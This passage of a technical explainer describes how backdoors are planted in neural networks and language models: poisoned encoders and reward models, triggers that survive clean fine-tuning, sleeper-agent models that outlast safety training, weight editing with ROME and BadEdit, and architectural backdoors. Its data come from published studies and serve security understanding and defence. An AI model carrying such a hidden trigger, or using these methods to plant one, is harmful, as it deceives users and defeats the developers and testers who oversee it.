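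The last row of the table shows an attempt to strengthen the backdoor. Gu and colleagues had found three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer that seemed to respond only to the trigger, and they increased the weights leading into those neurons. The paper's abstract reports a 25% drop in accuracy after retraining, which matches this amplified version (70.2 − 45.1 = 25.1), not the unamplified one. Amplification also reduced accuracy on clean signs to 4.4 points below the honest network's.

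### Backdoors in encoders

The Swedish network lost much of its backdoor because the attacker had no influence over the new final layers. *BadEncoder* (Jia, Liu and Gong, 2021) presents an attack for this situation that targets an image encoder, a network that turns a picture into a list of numbers called a feature vector. Users can train their own small classifier on the feature vectors from a published encoder.

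The attacker chooses a class that users are likely to include, such as "truck", and finds a picture r of that class. Let g be the original encoder and g′ the altered one, and let sim measure how similar two feature vectors are. The attacker trains g′ to minimise

−sim(g′(τ(x)), g′(r)) − λ₁ sim(g′(r), g(r)) − λ₂ sim(g′(x), g(x))

averaged over many ordinary pictures x. The trigger term gives any picture with the trigger nearly the same features as the truck. The reference term keeps the truck's own features close to what they were, and the clean term does this for ordinary pictures.

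The user then trains a classifier h on correctly labelled pictures. If h(g′(r)) is "truck" and g′(τ(x)) is almost equal to g′(r), then h will also label the triggered picture "truck". Nobody has interfered with the training of h, and the rule it learned is reasonable, but the features it receives from g′ are misleading.

Jia and colleagues removed each term in turn to test whether the attack needed it. With all three terms, the attack success rate was 99.73% and clean accuracy was 76.18%, compared with 76.14% for an unattacked encoder. Without the trigger term, the success rate fell to 9.48%, roughly chance for ten classes. Without the reference term, it was 59.15%. Removing the clean term cut clean accuracy to 50.08% and also cut the success rate to 9.09%, because the weaker classifier no longer labelled the reference picture a truck.

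The attack therefore depends on a classifier that the attacker never sees. Three truck photographs, each used alone as the reference picture, gave success rates of 99.73%, 11.64% and 0.23%. The user's classifier misclassified the two photographs with the low rates. An attacker can reduce this risk by using several reference pictures, and using all three together gave a success rate of 99.24%.

Across six combinations of encoder and task, the success rate ranged from 95.04% to 99.73%. These figures include triggered test images that already belonged to the target class. On photographs of house numbers, where the target was the most common digit, even classifiers that had not been attacked assigned 38% to 46% of triggered images to the target class. Excluding images that already belonged to the target class makes little difference when the success rate is close to 100%, however. If they made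 up 30% of the images, a rate of 99.14% would still mean at least 98.8% on the others.

Jia and colleagues also altered CLIP, which OpenAI had trained on 400 million image-text pairs. They didn't have those pairs, so they used a public set of 50,000 small photographs. The success rate was above 99% on all three tasks, and clean accuracy fell by at most 1.8 points. This supports the view that an attacker doesn't need the original training data. The choice of substitute data can matter, though. When they attacked a smaller encoder using only photographs of food, the success rate on house numbers was 84.8%.

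These experiments show how a backdoor can spread to many classifiers. In all of them the user left the encoder unchanged, so they don't show what happens if the user fine-tunes the encoder too.

### Corrupted reward models

An attacker can also reach a language model through the reward model that guides its training. In reinforcement learning, the language model writes an answer a to a prompt q, the reward model gives it a score r(q, a), and training adjusts the language model's weights to maximise

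mean of r(q, a) − β × D

where D measures how far the language model has moved from its starting point, and β sets the penalty for moving. A corrupted reward model scores ordinary conversations normally but gives high scores to the attacker's preferred answers when the prompt contains a trigger. The backdoor reaches the language model only if some of the training prompts contain the trigger, since the corrupted scores never arise otherwise.

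Shi, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested the idea in *BadGPT* using GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The backdoor worked 97.23% of the time in the reward model and 98.37% of the time in GPT-2 after reinforcement learning. GPT-2's accuracy on clean reviews was 92.64%, compared with 93.76% when the reward model had no backdoor.

That was a short, preliminary study of a task with two possible answers, and the attacker supplied the reward model and put the trigger in the prompts. The attack is harder for a dishonest rater who can only mislabel some of the human feedback. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, found that poisoning 0.5% of the feedback was enough to corrupt a reward model. But the backdoor reached the language model only when they poisoned about 5%, which they think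 is probably impractical.

### Why clean fine-tuning can miss a backdoor

Persistence is easiest to understand in the toy spam filter. Suppose the filter has a third input, t, which is 1 if an email contains the trigger and 0 otherwise:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃t + b

The attacker's training has set w₃ to −10 and left the other weights at w₁ = 2, w₂ = −1 and b = −1. The email with two links and one earlier message scores 2, so the filter blocks it. With the trigger added, it scores −8 and gets through.

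A user now fine-tunes the filter on clean emails. For training, the filter turns the score into a probability of spam, p = 1/(1 + e^(−score)), and the label z is 1 for spam and 0 for other mail. With the usual loss function for this kind of classifier, the gradient on w₁ is (p − z)x₁ and the gradient on w₃ is

(p − z)t

In a clean email t is 0, so this gradient is exactly zero, however wrong the prediction is. The weight w₃ therefore stays at −10 no matter how many clean emails the user trains on.

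Weight decay, a common setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each training step whatever the gradient, changes this result. If each step removes a fraction d of the weight, then after n steps w₃ is −10(1 − d)ⁿ. With d = 0.0001 and 10,000 steps, w₃ shrinks to about −3.7, which is still enough to get the email with a score of 2 past the filter.

Fine-tuning can also disable a backdoor without changing the trigger weight, w₃, by changing the other weights. An email with five links from a new sender scores 9, or −1 with the trigger. If fine-tuning doubles the other weights, the score rises to 18, or 8 with the trigger. The filter then blocks the email even with the trigger, because w₃ no longer outweighs the evidence that the email is spam.

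Kurita and colleagues give a general formula for this effect. If L_b is the loss on triggered examples, L_c is the loss on the user's clean examples and η is the learning rate, one step of clean fine-tuning changes L_b by approximately

−η ∇L_b · ∇L_c

The symbol ∇ stands for the list of gradients on all the weights, and the dot means multiplying the two lists weight by weight and adding up the results. If the sum is negative, fine-tuning increases L_b and weakens the backdoor. In the spam filter, w₃ adds nothing to the sum. The gradients conflict on the shared weights because clean training pushes a spam email's score up, while the backdoor needs it to stay down. For the email with a score of 2, the sum is only about −0.0002 because the altered filter is already almost certain of the attacker's answer. Kurita and colleagues used the formula to prepare a backdoor for later fine-tuning by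 adding a penalty for such conflicts to the attacker's loss.

Real networks seldom have an input reserved for the trigger, but a rare word in a language model comes close. For each word or piece of a word, the model stores a list of numbers called an embedding. Fine-tuning on text that never contains the rare word gives its embedding almost no gradient. However, the layers that take the embedding as input also process every other word, so fine-tuning does change them.

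Something similar can happen in image networks, many of which use neurons that output zero whenever their total input is negative. If such a neuron is silent on a clean picture, the gradients on the weights into and out of it are zero for that picture. The trigger neurons that Gu and colleagues found resemble this case, but the team identified them from averages over many pictures, and a neuron that is silent on average may still respond to some clean ones. A user can also discard the layers that take input from those neurons, as happened with the Swedish signs.

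### Backdoors after fine-tuning

Kurita and colleagues tested whether an attack on BERT, an early language model, survived when all of the model's weights were later fine-tuned on clean data. Their triggers were words rare in ordinary text. They took texts whose true label differed from the attacker's chosen label and measured how often adding the triggers made the model give the attacker's label. The table gives the results for their most persistent method. In some tests the attacker had the user's fine-tuning data, and in others only a different dataset for a similar task.

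| Task | Attacker's data | Usual fine-tuning | Higher learning rate and smaller batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | The user's | 100% | 63.1% |
| Sentiment of film reviews | Other reviews | 100% | 50.0–55.8% |
| Toxic language | The user's | 100% | 100% |
| Toxic language | Other posts | 96.7–100% | 81.7–91.3% |
| Spam | The user's | 57.8% | No result |
| Spam | Other emails | 60.5% | No result |

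On film reviews, the altered model's clean accuracy after the usual fine-tuning was between 92.2% and 92.4%, compared with 92.9% for an unaltered model. A buyer would be unlikely to notice the difference. The same triggers changed the unaltered model's answer only 4.2% of the time.

Spam detection was the hardest task to attack. Kurita and colleagues suspect that the spam emails contained such strong signs of spam that the trigger couldn't outweigh them, as with the five-link email above. When the attacker had only other emails to work with, the model also became much worse at recognising spam, so a user would probably have rejected it.

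The right-hand column shows that the attack's success depends on the user's settings. On film reviews, raising the learning rate alone reduced the success rate from 100% to 65.0%, while using smaller batches alone reduced it only to 99.7%. Kurita and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning with a learning rate close to the point where training breaks down can be an effective countermeasure. However, the honest model's accuracy also fell from 92.9% to 90.9% under the harsher settings. They found no benefit from weight decay, but they tested only a very small amount (0.00001), so we can infer little about stronger decay.

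The attack's success also depends on whether the attacker prepares for later fine-tuning. A simpler attack, which trained on poisoned examples without accounting for later fine-tuning, also had a 100% success rate on film reviews in three of four tests under the usual settings, but only 14.5% in the fourth. Under the harsher settings, its success rate was between 10.3% and 39.5%.

A trigger can be a familiar word as well as an obscure string of letters. Kurita and colleagues also used the names of five technology companies and again reached 100% on film reviews. What matters is how often the word appears in the user's fine-tuning data, and a well-known software company's name can still be rare in film reviews.

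### Backdoors after safety training

BERT classifiers are small, and their users fine-tune them for narrow tasks. Chatbot developers use safety training, which is meant to change the model's general behaviour and so might also remove a backdoor. Hubinger and colleagues tested this in 2024 on "sleeper agents", language models that behaved normally until a trigger appeared and then pursued a harmful goal. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the backdoors could survive supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback and adversarial training, in which developers look for inputs that cause bad behaviour and train the model to respond safely to them.

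The gradient example suggests why. Safety training teaches the model how to respond to the prompts in the training data. If none of those prompts contains the trigger, the training does little or nothing to correct the weights that respond only to the trigger.

Adversarial training sometimes made matters worse, because models learned to recognise their triggers more precisely. This would be expected if the developers' prompts resembled the trigger but did not contain it. Training would then penalise the harmful behaviour on those prompts but leave it in place for the real trigger, so the model would look safer in every test the developers had thought of.

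### Merging and quantisation

Users also change weights without further training examples, by merging models or by quantisation, which rounds the weights so the model needs less memory. Both methods can affect a backdoor, as in the spam filter example.

Averaging the tampered filter with a clean copy, in which w₃ is 0, gives w₃ = −5. The trigger still gets an email with a score of 2 through the filter, but not one with a score of 9. Adding more clean copies weakens the backdoor further. If the other models were derived from the same tampered filter, they also have w₃ = −10, so averaging doesn't change w₃.

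Yang and colleagues describe a defence by Zhang and colleagues that uses this kind of dilution. It mixes the weights of a backdoored BERT with clean weights, then fine-tunes the mixture on a small clean dataset. It also removes suspicious word embeddings, so it does not rely on mixing alone. The defence requires a clean version of the model, which may not exist.

Rounding moves a weight by at most half the distance between adjacent permitted values. If the filter stores only whole numbers, w₃ = −10 stays the same. Rounding can also strengthen a weak backdoor. Suppose w₃ is −0.6, and an email with one link arrives from a new sender. It scores 1 without the trigger and 0.4 with it, so the filter blocks it either way. After rounding, w₃ is −1, so the email with the trigger scores 0 and gets through.

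A large network has billions of weights, and the effects of rounding them can add up or cancel out, so you cannot predict the result from the arithmetic for a single weight. A success rate measured on the original model may not hold for the quantised version, so anyone who plans to run the quantised version should test it.

### Whether retraining weakens the attack

Yang and colleagues write that, for traditional models, "attack performance will decrease after retraining". In the experiments, retraining did tend to weaken attacks. The road-sign backdoor lost most of its strength when a user replaced the final layers, and a higher learning rate roughly halved the attack's success rate on film reviews when the attacker didn't have the user's data.

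That claim doesn't hold in general, because several attacks on BERT still worked every time after the user had fine-tuned all of its weights. The survey itself cites a counterexample, Liang and colleagues' BadCLIP backdoor, which remains effective after fine-tuning on clean images. It also describes how attackers have adapted to retraining. Some earlier attacks placed the backdoor in word embeddings, which Yang and colleagues consider vulnerable to retraining. Mei and colleagues avoided this weakness by placing it in the encoder.

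Whether a backdoor survives further training depends mainly on whether the user's data activates the weights that hold it, how far training moves the surrounding weights, and whether the attacker prepared for further training. The distinction between traditional and pre-trained models explains little. Retraining from random weights on clean data would remove any backdoor stored in the weights, but not one built into the architecture, and few users can afford it.

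A weaker backdoor can still be useful to an attacker. Under the harsher settings, the triggers changed BERT's answer on at least half of the film reviews, compared with 6.3% for a model without the backdoor. An attacker with a 50% chance of getting a message past a filter could reword it and try again after a failure. If the attempts were independent, the chance that at least one of three would succeed is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%.

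## Editing chosen weights directly

The toy spam filter has so few weights that an attacker can see which one to change. A language model has billions, and its file contains no description of what each one does. To change one behaviour without further training, an attacker first needs some idea of where the model stores it. Research on how language models recall facts provided such an idea, and an attacker can use the mathematics for correcting a stored fact to plant a backdoor.

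### A layer as a store of keys and values

A transformer consists of many similar blocks, each with an attention part, which moves information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward part, which processes each position separately. The feed-forward part turns its input into a list of numbers k and multiplies k by a matrix of weights W. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) treats W as a memory in which k is a key and Wk is the value stored under it. When a model completes the sentence "The Space Needle is located in the city of", the key stands for the Space Needle, and the value carries what the model has learned about it, including its city.

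Suppose somebody wants the key k to retrieve a new value v. The simplest edit is

W′ = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ/(kᵀk)

Here v − Wk is the gap between the value the editor wants and the value the layer gives now. kᵀ is k written as a row, and kᵀk is the squared length of k. Every row of the added matrix is a multiple of kᵀ, which makes this a "rank-one" edit. Multiplying W′ by k gives Wk + (v − Wk), which is v.

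Take a layer with two inputs and two outputs, where W is the identity matrix, so every input comes out unchanged. Let k = (1,0) and v = (0,1). The gap v − Wk is (−1,1), and the edited matrix is

W′ = [0 0; 1 1]

with a semicolon between the rows. It sends (1,0) to (0,1), as intended, and still sends (0,1) to (0,1). But it sends (1,1) to (0,2), whereas the original layer left (1,1) as it was. Nobody asked for that change. In general, the edit shifts the output for an input x by

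(v − Wk)(kᵀx)/(kᵀk)

so the side effect depends on kᵀx, the overlap between x and the edited key. The input (0,1) has no overlap with (1,0) and is safe. In a language model, an edit to the Space Needle is most likely to disturb facts about related subjects, such as other landmarks in Seattle.

### How ROME and MEMIT limit the side effects

Meng and colleagues refined the formula in a method they call Rank-One Model Editing (ROME):

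W′ = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

The matrix C equals KKᵀ, where the columns of K are the layer's usual keys, so it describes which directions those keys point in. Meng and colleagues estimated it from a sample of Wikipedia text. If C is the identity matrix, the formula reduces to the simple edit. Otherwise, the edit still sends k exactly to v, but with the smallest possible total change to the layer's outputs for its usual keys.

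In the two-input example, suppose that nine of every ten usual keys are (1,1) and the tenth is (0,1). ROME sends (1,1) to (0.9, 1.1), which is much closer to the original than the simple edit's (0,2), but it sends the rarer key (0,1) to (0.9, 0.1). Over the ten keys, the total squared error is 18 with the simple edit and 1.8 with ROME. ROME moves the damage to inputs that seldom occur, so a test on typical inputs will show little of it.

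The editor also has to choose the layer, the key and the value. To find the layer, Meng and colleagues ran GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, on 1,000 factual statements. They added noise to the subject's name, which lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average, and then restored the model's internal states one at a time. Restoring a single state in a middle layer, at the last piece of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. For the key, they averaged the layer's response to the subject in several contexts. They found the value by searching numerically for a v that makes the model give the new answer while still treating the subject as the same kind of thing. ROME therefore optimises one list of numbers rather than the weights.

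"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" tests ROME by inserting 7,500 false facts into GPT-2 XL, one at a time, and compares it with fine-tuning a single layer. The first two columns give the share of cases in which the model preferred the false answer to the true one. The last column gives the share of neighbouring facts for which it still preferred the true answer.

| Method | Edited statement | Rephrased statement | Neighbouring facts still right |
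|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| ROME | 100% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

Ordinary fine-tuning spread the falsehood to neighbouring subjects. With a limit on the weight changes, the fine-tuned model repeated the falsehood only in the original wording. ROME mostly avoided both problems. The larger GPT-J, with 6 billion weights, kept neighbouring facts in 78.9% of cases after ROME and 10.3% after ordinary fine-tuning. Human readers found text from the ROME models somewhat less fluent than text from models fine-tuned with the limit.

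Meng and colleagues warn that someone could use such edits to add misinformation to a model. The attack would need no special trigger, because anyone who asked about the subject would receive the false answer. However, the model stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", so editing one leaves the other intact.

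ROME handles one fact at a time. Its successor, MEMIT, changes several layers and can insert many facts together, about 100 times as many as other approaches according to *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022). *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) describes the main mathematical difference. ROME treats the new value as a condition that the edit must meet exactly, while MEMIT includes it in a least-squares compromise with everything the layer already stores. For one new pair and one layer, the compromise is

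W′ = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ(C + kkᵀ)⁻¹

In the example, this makes ROME's change at about 53% of its size, so k = (1,0) goes to (0.47, 0.53) instead of (0,1). The new pair counts no more than any one of the ten usual keys. An exact solution for thousands of new pairs may not exist, but the least-squares version always has a solution that a computer can calculate in one step.

Neither method removes the side effects altogether. When *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) applied MEMIT edits to GPT-J one after another, the share of neighbouring facts that stayed correct fell steadily, as it had with ROME. However, ROME lost almost three times as many of the earlier edits as MEMIT. This build-up matters less to an attacker who wants one backdoor than to a developer updating a model with thousands of corrections.

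### A backdoor as a stored fact

A backdoor resembles a fact in that a certain key should produce a set answer. Li, Li and colleagues (2024) say in *BadEdit* that they were the first to plant a backdoor by editing it into a model like a fact. Their attacker downloads a clean open-weight model, edits it and passes it on as a competitive general-purpose model.

A trigger is harder to store than a fact about the Space Needle because it can appear in any sentence. The words around it change its key, so a single key would work in some sentences and fail in others. Li and colleagues therefore took keys from several example sentences with the trigger added. To protect the model's normal answers, they also calculated a second edit from the same sentences without the trigger, then added the two edits together. The second edit serves the same purpose as the clean term in the loss function of an attacker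 who uses training.

The attack needed only 15 example sentences for each task. The main experiments used GPT-2 XL and GPT-J on film reviews, news topics, factual statements and conversation. Without any later training, the attack succeeded at least 99.8% of the time on the first three tasks and between 96% and 97% of the time on conversation. Clean accuracy fell by at most 0.61 percentage points, and scores on two unrelated question-answering tasks changed just as little.

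The small side effects are less impressive where the model performed poorly before editing. Without worked examples in the prompt, GPT-2 XL classified only 57.8% of clean film reviews correctly. Guessing would score about 50%, so the model had little accuracy to lose. The test with worked examples is more informative because the unedited model scored 86.12%, and the edited model scored 86.08%.

The backdoor also survived fine-tuning on the full clean dataset for each classification task. Its success rate stayed above 99.9% in GPT-2 XL, but in GPT-J it fell to 89.3% on film reviews and 85.1% on news topics. As in the attacks on BERT, the triggers were rare in ordinary text, which helps a backdoor survive clean fine-tuning. Training the model to follow instructions reduced the success rate in conversation to between 82% and 85%.

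GPT-2 XL dates from 2019 and GPT-J from 2021, and both are small by current standards. The experiments are now mainly of historical interest, as proof that an attacker can add a backdoor without a training run.

### Last-layer edits to face-recognition models

A face-recognition model typically turns each photograph into a feature vector and classifies two photographs as showing the same person if their vectors are close enough. It can therefore compare people who never appeared in its training data. In *Facial Misrecognition Systems*, Zehavi, Nitzan and Shamir (2023) made an even simpler edit to such a model by applying a linear transformation to its last weight matrix. They used no training or optimisation and needed only some photographs of the people they targeted.

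Their edits were meant either to hide a person, so that the model would no longer match two photographs of them, or to merge two people, so that the model would treat them as the same person. A linear transformation can do either. Suppose two photographs of one person have the vectors (10, 1, 0) and (10, −1, 0), which point in almost the same direction (the cosine of the angle between them is 0.98). Deleting the first coordinate hides the person, because the vectors become (0, 1, 0) and (0, −1, 0), which point in opposite directions. Merging works by deleting the direction in which two people differ. If one person is at (1, 0, 0) and the other at (0, 1, 0), deleting the direction (1, −1, 0) sends both to (½, ½, 0) and does not move a third person at (0, 0, 1).

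The feature vectors in these experiments had 512 numbers, so a model can lose one direction and still tell other people apart. When Zehavi and colleagues hid ten celebrities one at a time, the model failed to match two photographs of the same celebrity 97.02% to 98.31% of the time. When they edited the model to merge the actors Morgan Freeman and Scarlett Johansson, it matched photographs of one with photographs of the other 98.47% of the time. In most cases, accuracy on other people fell by less than 0.05%. Hiding all ten celebrities in the same model lowered the success rate for each by no more than 1.01%, so several attackers could alter one model without knowing about each other.

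Zehavi and colleagues placed strict limits on the attacker, who has no access to the system after deployment and doesn't know which stored photographs it will use for comparison. The attacker also can't edit the new photographs or control the lighting, the pose or what the person wears. These limits match conditions at a border crossing, where an officer may ask a traveller to take off glasses and a passport photograph is hard to replace. The targeted person's own face activates the behaviour, so the attack needs no added trigger.

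The attacker still has to get the altered model into the system. Zehavi and colleagues assume that the attacker uploads it as a fine-tuned version of a public model, which is plausible because many developers retrain only the last layer. This practice can also defeat the attack, because replacing that layer with a new one trained from scratch removes the edit.

### Edits to 18 language models

The experiments so far each involved a few models, so it is unclear how widely such edits work. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) attempted to insert backdoors into 18 models from 14 architecture families, ranging from 124 million to 31 billion weights. The method falls between direct editing and training. It calculates gradients for the attacker's chosen output, as training does, but each step changes only the row of weights with the largest gradient.

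The best result was on Phi-2, a Microsoft model. After 300 steps, which took 332 seconds, the model produced a short marker word in response to the trigger. The attack changed 6,092 of the model's 2,779,683,840 weights, or about 0.0002%, all in the word embeddings and the output layer.

To look for side effects, Tanveer ran both versions on eight fixed prompts and compared their predictions for the next token at each position. The most likely token was the same every time. The average KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical, was 0.000015. For comparison, two copies of GPT-2 that Tanveer fine-tuned on the same text with different random seeds had an average divergence of 0.0566, about 3,770 times as much. Because GPT-2 is a different model, this is only a rough guide to what counts as a small difference in Phi-2.

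The edit barely changed Phi-2's predictions on the eight prompts, but this doesn't show that it left the model's other behaviour intact. Tanveer compared predictions along the supplied text, not complete answers, and did not measure accuracy on any task. Even if the eight prompts had been a random sample of what users type, finding no visible change in them would be compatible with changes in up to 31% of all prompts, at the 95% confidence level.

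The marker result shows that changing very few weights can be enough to make a model produce a chosen output. But a run counted as successful if the marker appeared anywhere in one generated continuation, so there is no attack success rate to compare with the ones that Li and colleagues reported. The marker is also harmless, whereas a more dangerous backdoor might make the model write a request to run a program on the user's computer. On Phi-2, Tanveer's attempt to insert a longer request in that format still failed after 10,000 steps. Inserting the same kind of request worked on GPT-2, Mistral-7B and Qwen3-8B, though whether the program would run depends on the software that receives the model's output and the permissions that software has.

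The results for the short marker varied widely between models.

| Result | Models |
|---|---|
| Produced the marker with the standard step size | GPT-2, Phi-2, Phi-4-mini, Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen3-8B |
| Produced it only with larger steps | OLMo-2-7B, gpt-oss-20b |
| Failed at first, then produced it with three of four triggers in a follow-up | Gemma-2-2B |
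| Did not produce it in any completed run | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen2.5-7B, StableLM-2-1.6B |
| Incomplete records or a different test | Gemma-4-31B, Mamba-2-2.7B, RWKV-7-2.9B |

A failure here means only that one procedure didn't work within its limits, so the model may still be vulnerable. Gemma-2-2B would have looked resistant if Tanveer had tried only the first trigger. Most models had a single run at each setting, and the triggers, numerical formats and numbers of steps differed, so the table can't show which architectures are easier to attack. Tanveer cites Zeng and colleagues' results with another method as a reason not to infer that Gemma-4-31B is immune.

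Phi-2 was also unusual in how little its other behaviour changed. Tanveer measured the side effects in six altered models, and only Phi-2 stayed below the chosen divergence limit of 0.01 on every prompt. In Llama-3.2-3B, the most likely next token changed at about one position in eight. Phi-4-mini produced the marker, but its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose from about 33 to 10,894. A user would notice at once that the model was broken. The damage may have occurred because the loss that guided the edits covered only the attacker's output and did nothing to preserve ordinary behaviour.

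The backdoors were also fragile. Tanveer rounded the weights of the three altered models that had reliably reproduced the marker (Phi-2, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B), and none produced the exact marker at either 8-bit or 4-bit precision. The test imitated quantisation rather than using the formats in which people usually distribute compressed models, and an attacker who expected rounding could prepare for it. Small edits can still be detected. The changed rows in Phi-2 stood out sharply when compared with the original, and in a separate test Tanveer's scanner gave its strongest warning for four of five backdoored models.

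### Direct editing compared with further training

Li and colleagues compare the two approaches most directly. They planted the same film-review backdoor in GPT-2 XL, once by editing chosen weights and once by fine-tuning all of them, and then tested both models on an unrelated question-answering task. The clean model scored 44.5% on that task.

| | Direct editing | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
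| Example sentences | 15 | 67,349 |
| Time | 120 seconds | 7,780 seconds |
| GPU memory | 10.4 GB | 60.0 GB |
| Weights changed | 31 million | 1.5 billion |
| Attack success rate | 100% | 99.3% |
| Score on the unrelated task | 44.3% | 31.6% |

Direct editing needs less data than fine-tuning, but the gap is smaller than the figures of 15 and 67,349 examples suggest. In another test, fine-tuning on 1,500 examples gave a success rate of 97.4%, and fine-tuning on only 15 gave 73.7%. The figure of 15 for direct editing also excludes the general text needed to estimate C, although such text is easy to find.

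Direct editing was about 65 times as fast as fine-tuning and used about a sixth of the memory. On GPT-J, it took 380 seconds, compared with about four and a half hours for fine-tuning. Anyone who can rent a suitable GPU can afford either method, so the saving matters most to an attacker who wants to alter many models or try many versions. Tanveer's editing method was often slower than the one used on GPT-J. Inserting the short marker took 53 minutes on Mistral-7B, and the longer request took more than two hours.

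Direct editing can change less of a model's other behaviour than fine-tuning does. In Li and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning lowered GPT-2 XL's score on an unrelated task by more than a quarter. The comparison is biased towards editing, because they poisoned half of the fine-tuning examples and trained on one narrow task. An attacker who mixed in more varied clean data might do less damage. The side effects of editing also depend on the method, not on the number of weights changed. Li and colleagues changed about 2% of the weights in GPT-2 XL and left its other abilities almost intact, while Tanveer's edits to Phi-4-mini changed a single weight matrix and ruined the model.

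Direct editing demands more expertise because the editor has to choose the layer and calculate the change. None of Tanveer's random changes to GPT-2, Phi-2 and Phi-4-mini produced the marker in 500 steps. Published code reduces the expertise needed, and Meng and colleagues released theirs with an interactive demonstration. *Autonomous Parameter Surgery* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a language model made backdoor edits to three small models without a human choosing the layer or the formula, and that each run cost $1.74 on average.

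Training is still more flexible than editing weights directly. ROME edits associations between a subject and an answer, and Meng and colleagues did not test it on logical, spatial or numerical knowledge. An attacker can easily describe a backdoor that flips a label as one key and one value, but can't easily describe a change in behaviour across a whole conversation that way. Training needs only examples of the behaviour. It also lets the attacker prepare for the user's later fine-tuning, as Kurita and colleagues did.

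## Changing the architecture, the template or the decoding settings

Retraining a model from random weights on clean data removes the attacks in the last two sections, but it doesn't remove an attack built into the architecture. The architecture is a program, and its operations stay the same whatever the weights are. Developers also publish other files with the weights, such as the chat template and the default decoding settings. An attacker can alter these files without changing the architecture or the weights.

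### A backdoor without learned weights

In the earlier spam filter with a backdoor, the attacker's training had set a learned weight, w₃, to −10. Suppose the attacker writes the backdoor into the filter's program instead:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b − 1000t

As before, t is 1 if an email contains the trigger and 0 otherwise. The number 1000 is a constant in the program, so training never adjusts it. On clean emails the last term is zero, and the filter learns and scores exactly as it would without the backdoor. A user can replace w₁, w₂ and b with random numbers and train on millions of clean emails, but the trigger will still subtract 1000 from the score. The earlier filter could block an email with five links despite the trigger once its other weights were doubled. With this filter, the same email would score 18 − 1000 = −982 and get through.

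Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks*, built this kind of backdoor into image classifiers. They added a connection from the original image to a layer near the end of the network, and placed a trigger detector on that connection. The detector has to read the original image because the attacker doesn't know what weights the user will train, and so can't predict what the trigger will look like after several layers. It uses only fixed operations, such as taking averages over small patches of pixels. It outputs roughly zero for an ordinary image, but for an image with the trigger it outputs a number large enough to outweigh the signals from the rest of the network.

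False alarms are a problem for the attacker. If the spam filter's trigger were a phrase common in spam, the filter would make large errors during the user's training, and training would adjust the other weights to compensate. Bober-Irizar and colleagues first built a detector for a white patch, which ordinary photographs may contain. They replaced it with a detector for a small black-and-white checkerboard, which is less likely to appear by chance. They conclude that the path from trigger to output should contain no learned weights that could cancel the signal. Their design still passes through the network's learned final layers, but clean training does not push those layers to counteract a signal that almost never appears.

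### Direct use, fine-tuning and retraining

Bober-Irizar and colleagues tested the backdoor in three settings, which differ in how much of the attacker's model the user keeps. In the simplest, the user runs the model as delivered. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, where random guessing would score about 10%.

| Attack | Clean images | Images with the trigger |
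|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 77.8% |
| BadNets (poisoned training data) | 81.2% | 10.1% |
| Handcrafted (direct changes to the weights) | 77.0% | 19.6% |
| Architectural backdoor | 80.2% | 10.0% |

They trained 50 models for each attack and reported the best one, since an attacker could also choose which model to publish. The reported results are therefore better than a typical attempt would give. The architectural backdoor did no better than BadNets here, so an attacker gains little by altering the architecture if victims run the model unchanged.

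In the fine-tuning setting, the attacker published a classifier for German traffic signs, and the user fine-tuned it on a smaller set of Belgian signs. The Handcrafted backdoor disappeared after one pass through the Belgian data, and the BadNets backdoor faded gradually. The architectural backdoor remained effective throughout.

In the retraining setting, the user kept only the architecture, reset every weight and trained the network to recognise 12 celebrities. The trigger cut the new network's accuracy by a factor of about eight, to the level of random guessing. In one example, the network labelled every triggered photograph as Will Smith. The backdoor also modestly lowered accuracy on clean photographs. With BadNets and Handcrafted, the trigger had no more effect than on an unattacked network.

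The two weight-based attacks were bound to fail, because resetting the weights erases the attacker's changes. The architectural backdoor's success is more informative, because the attacker knew neither the new task nor its classes. This backdoor depends on the user keeping the attacker's code, and rewriting the network from a published description would remove it. However, Bober-Irizar and colleagues note that people very often copy model definitions from public projects. Different versions of standard networks already circulate, so a small discrepancy would not necessarily arouse suspicion.

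The attacker also can't choose which wrong answer the model gives. A huge number will disrupt the final layers, but the resulting label depends on the weights the user trains. Bober-Irizar and colleagues suggest that an attacker could gain more control by connecting the detector differently to different classes. They also searched automatically for backdoored architectures, but the effects were too small to matter and disappeared within a few rounds of fine-tuning.

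Later researchers reported similar persistence on a larger task. According to *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning*, a survey by Childress, Collyer and Knapp (2025), Langford and colleagues reset a network's weights and retrained it on clean photographs from ImageNet, a large image collection. Their architectural backdoor still had an attack success rate of 96.2%, while a BadNets backdoor's rate fell below 2%.

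### Language models and shared servers

The detector is easier to build for a language model because text is input as numbered tokens, so the program can check for an exact number instead of recognising a pattern of pixels. Miah and Bi (2024), in *Exploiting the Vulnerability of Large Language Models via Defense-Aware Architectural Backdoor*, added a module that injects strong random noise into the model's internal signals when trigger words appear. Although the title refers to large language models, their main targets were BERT and the smaller DistilBERT, which are very small by current standards.

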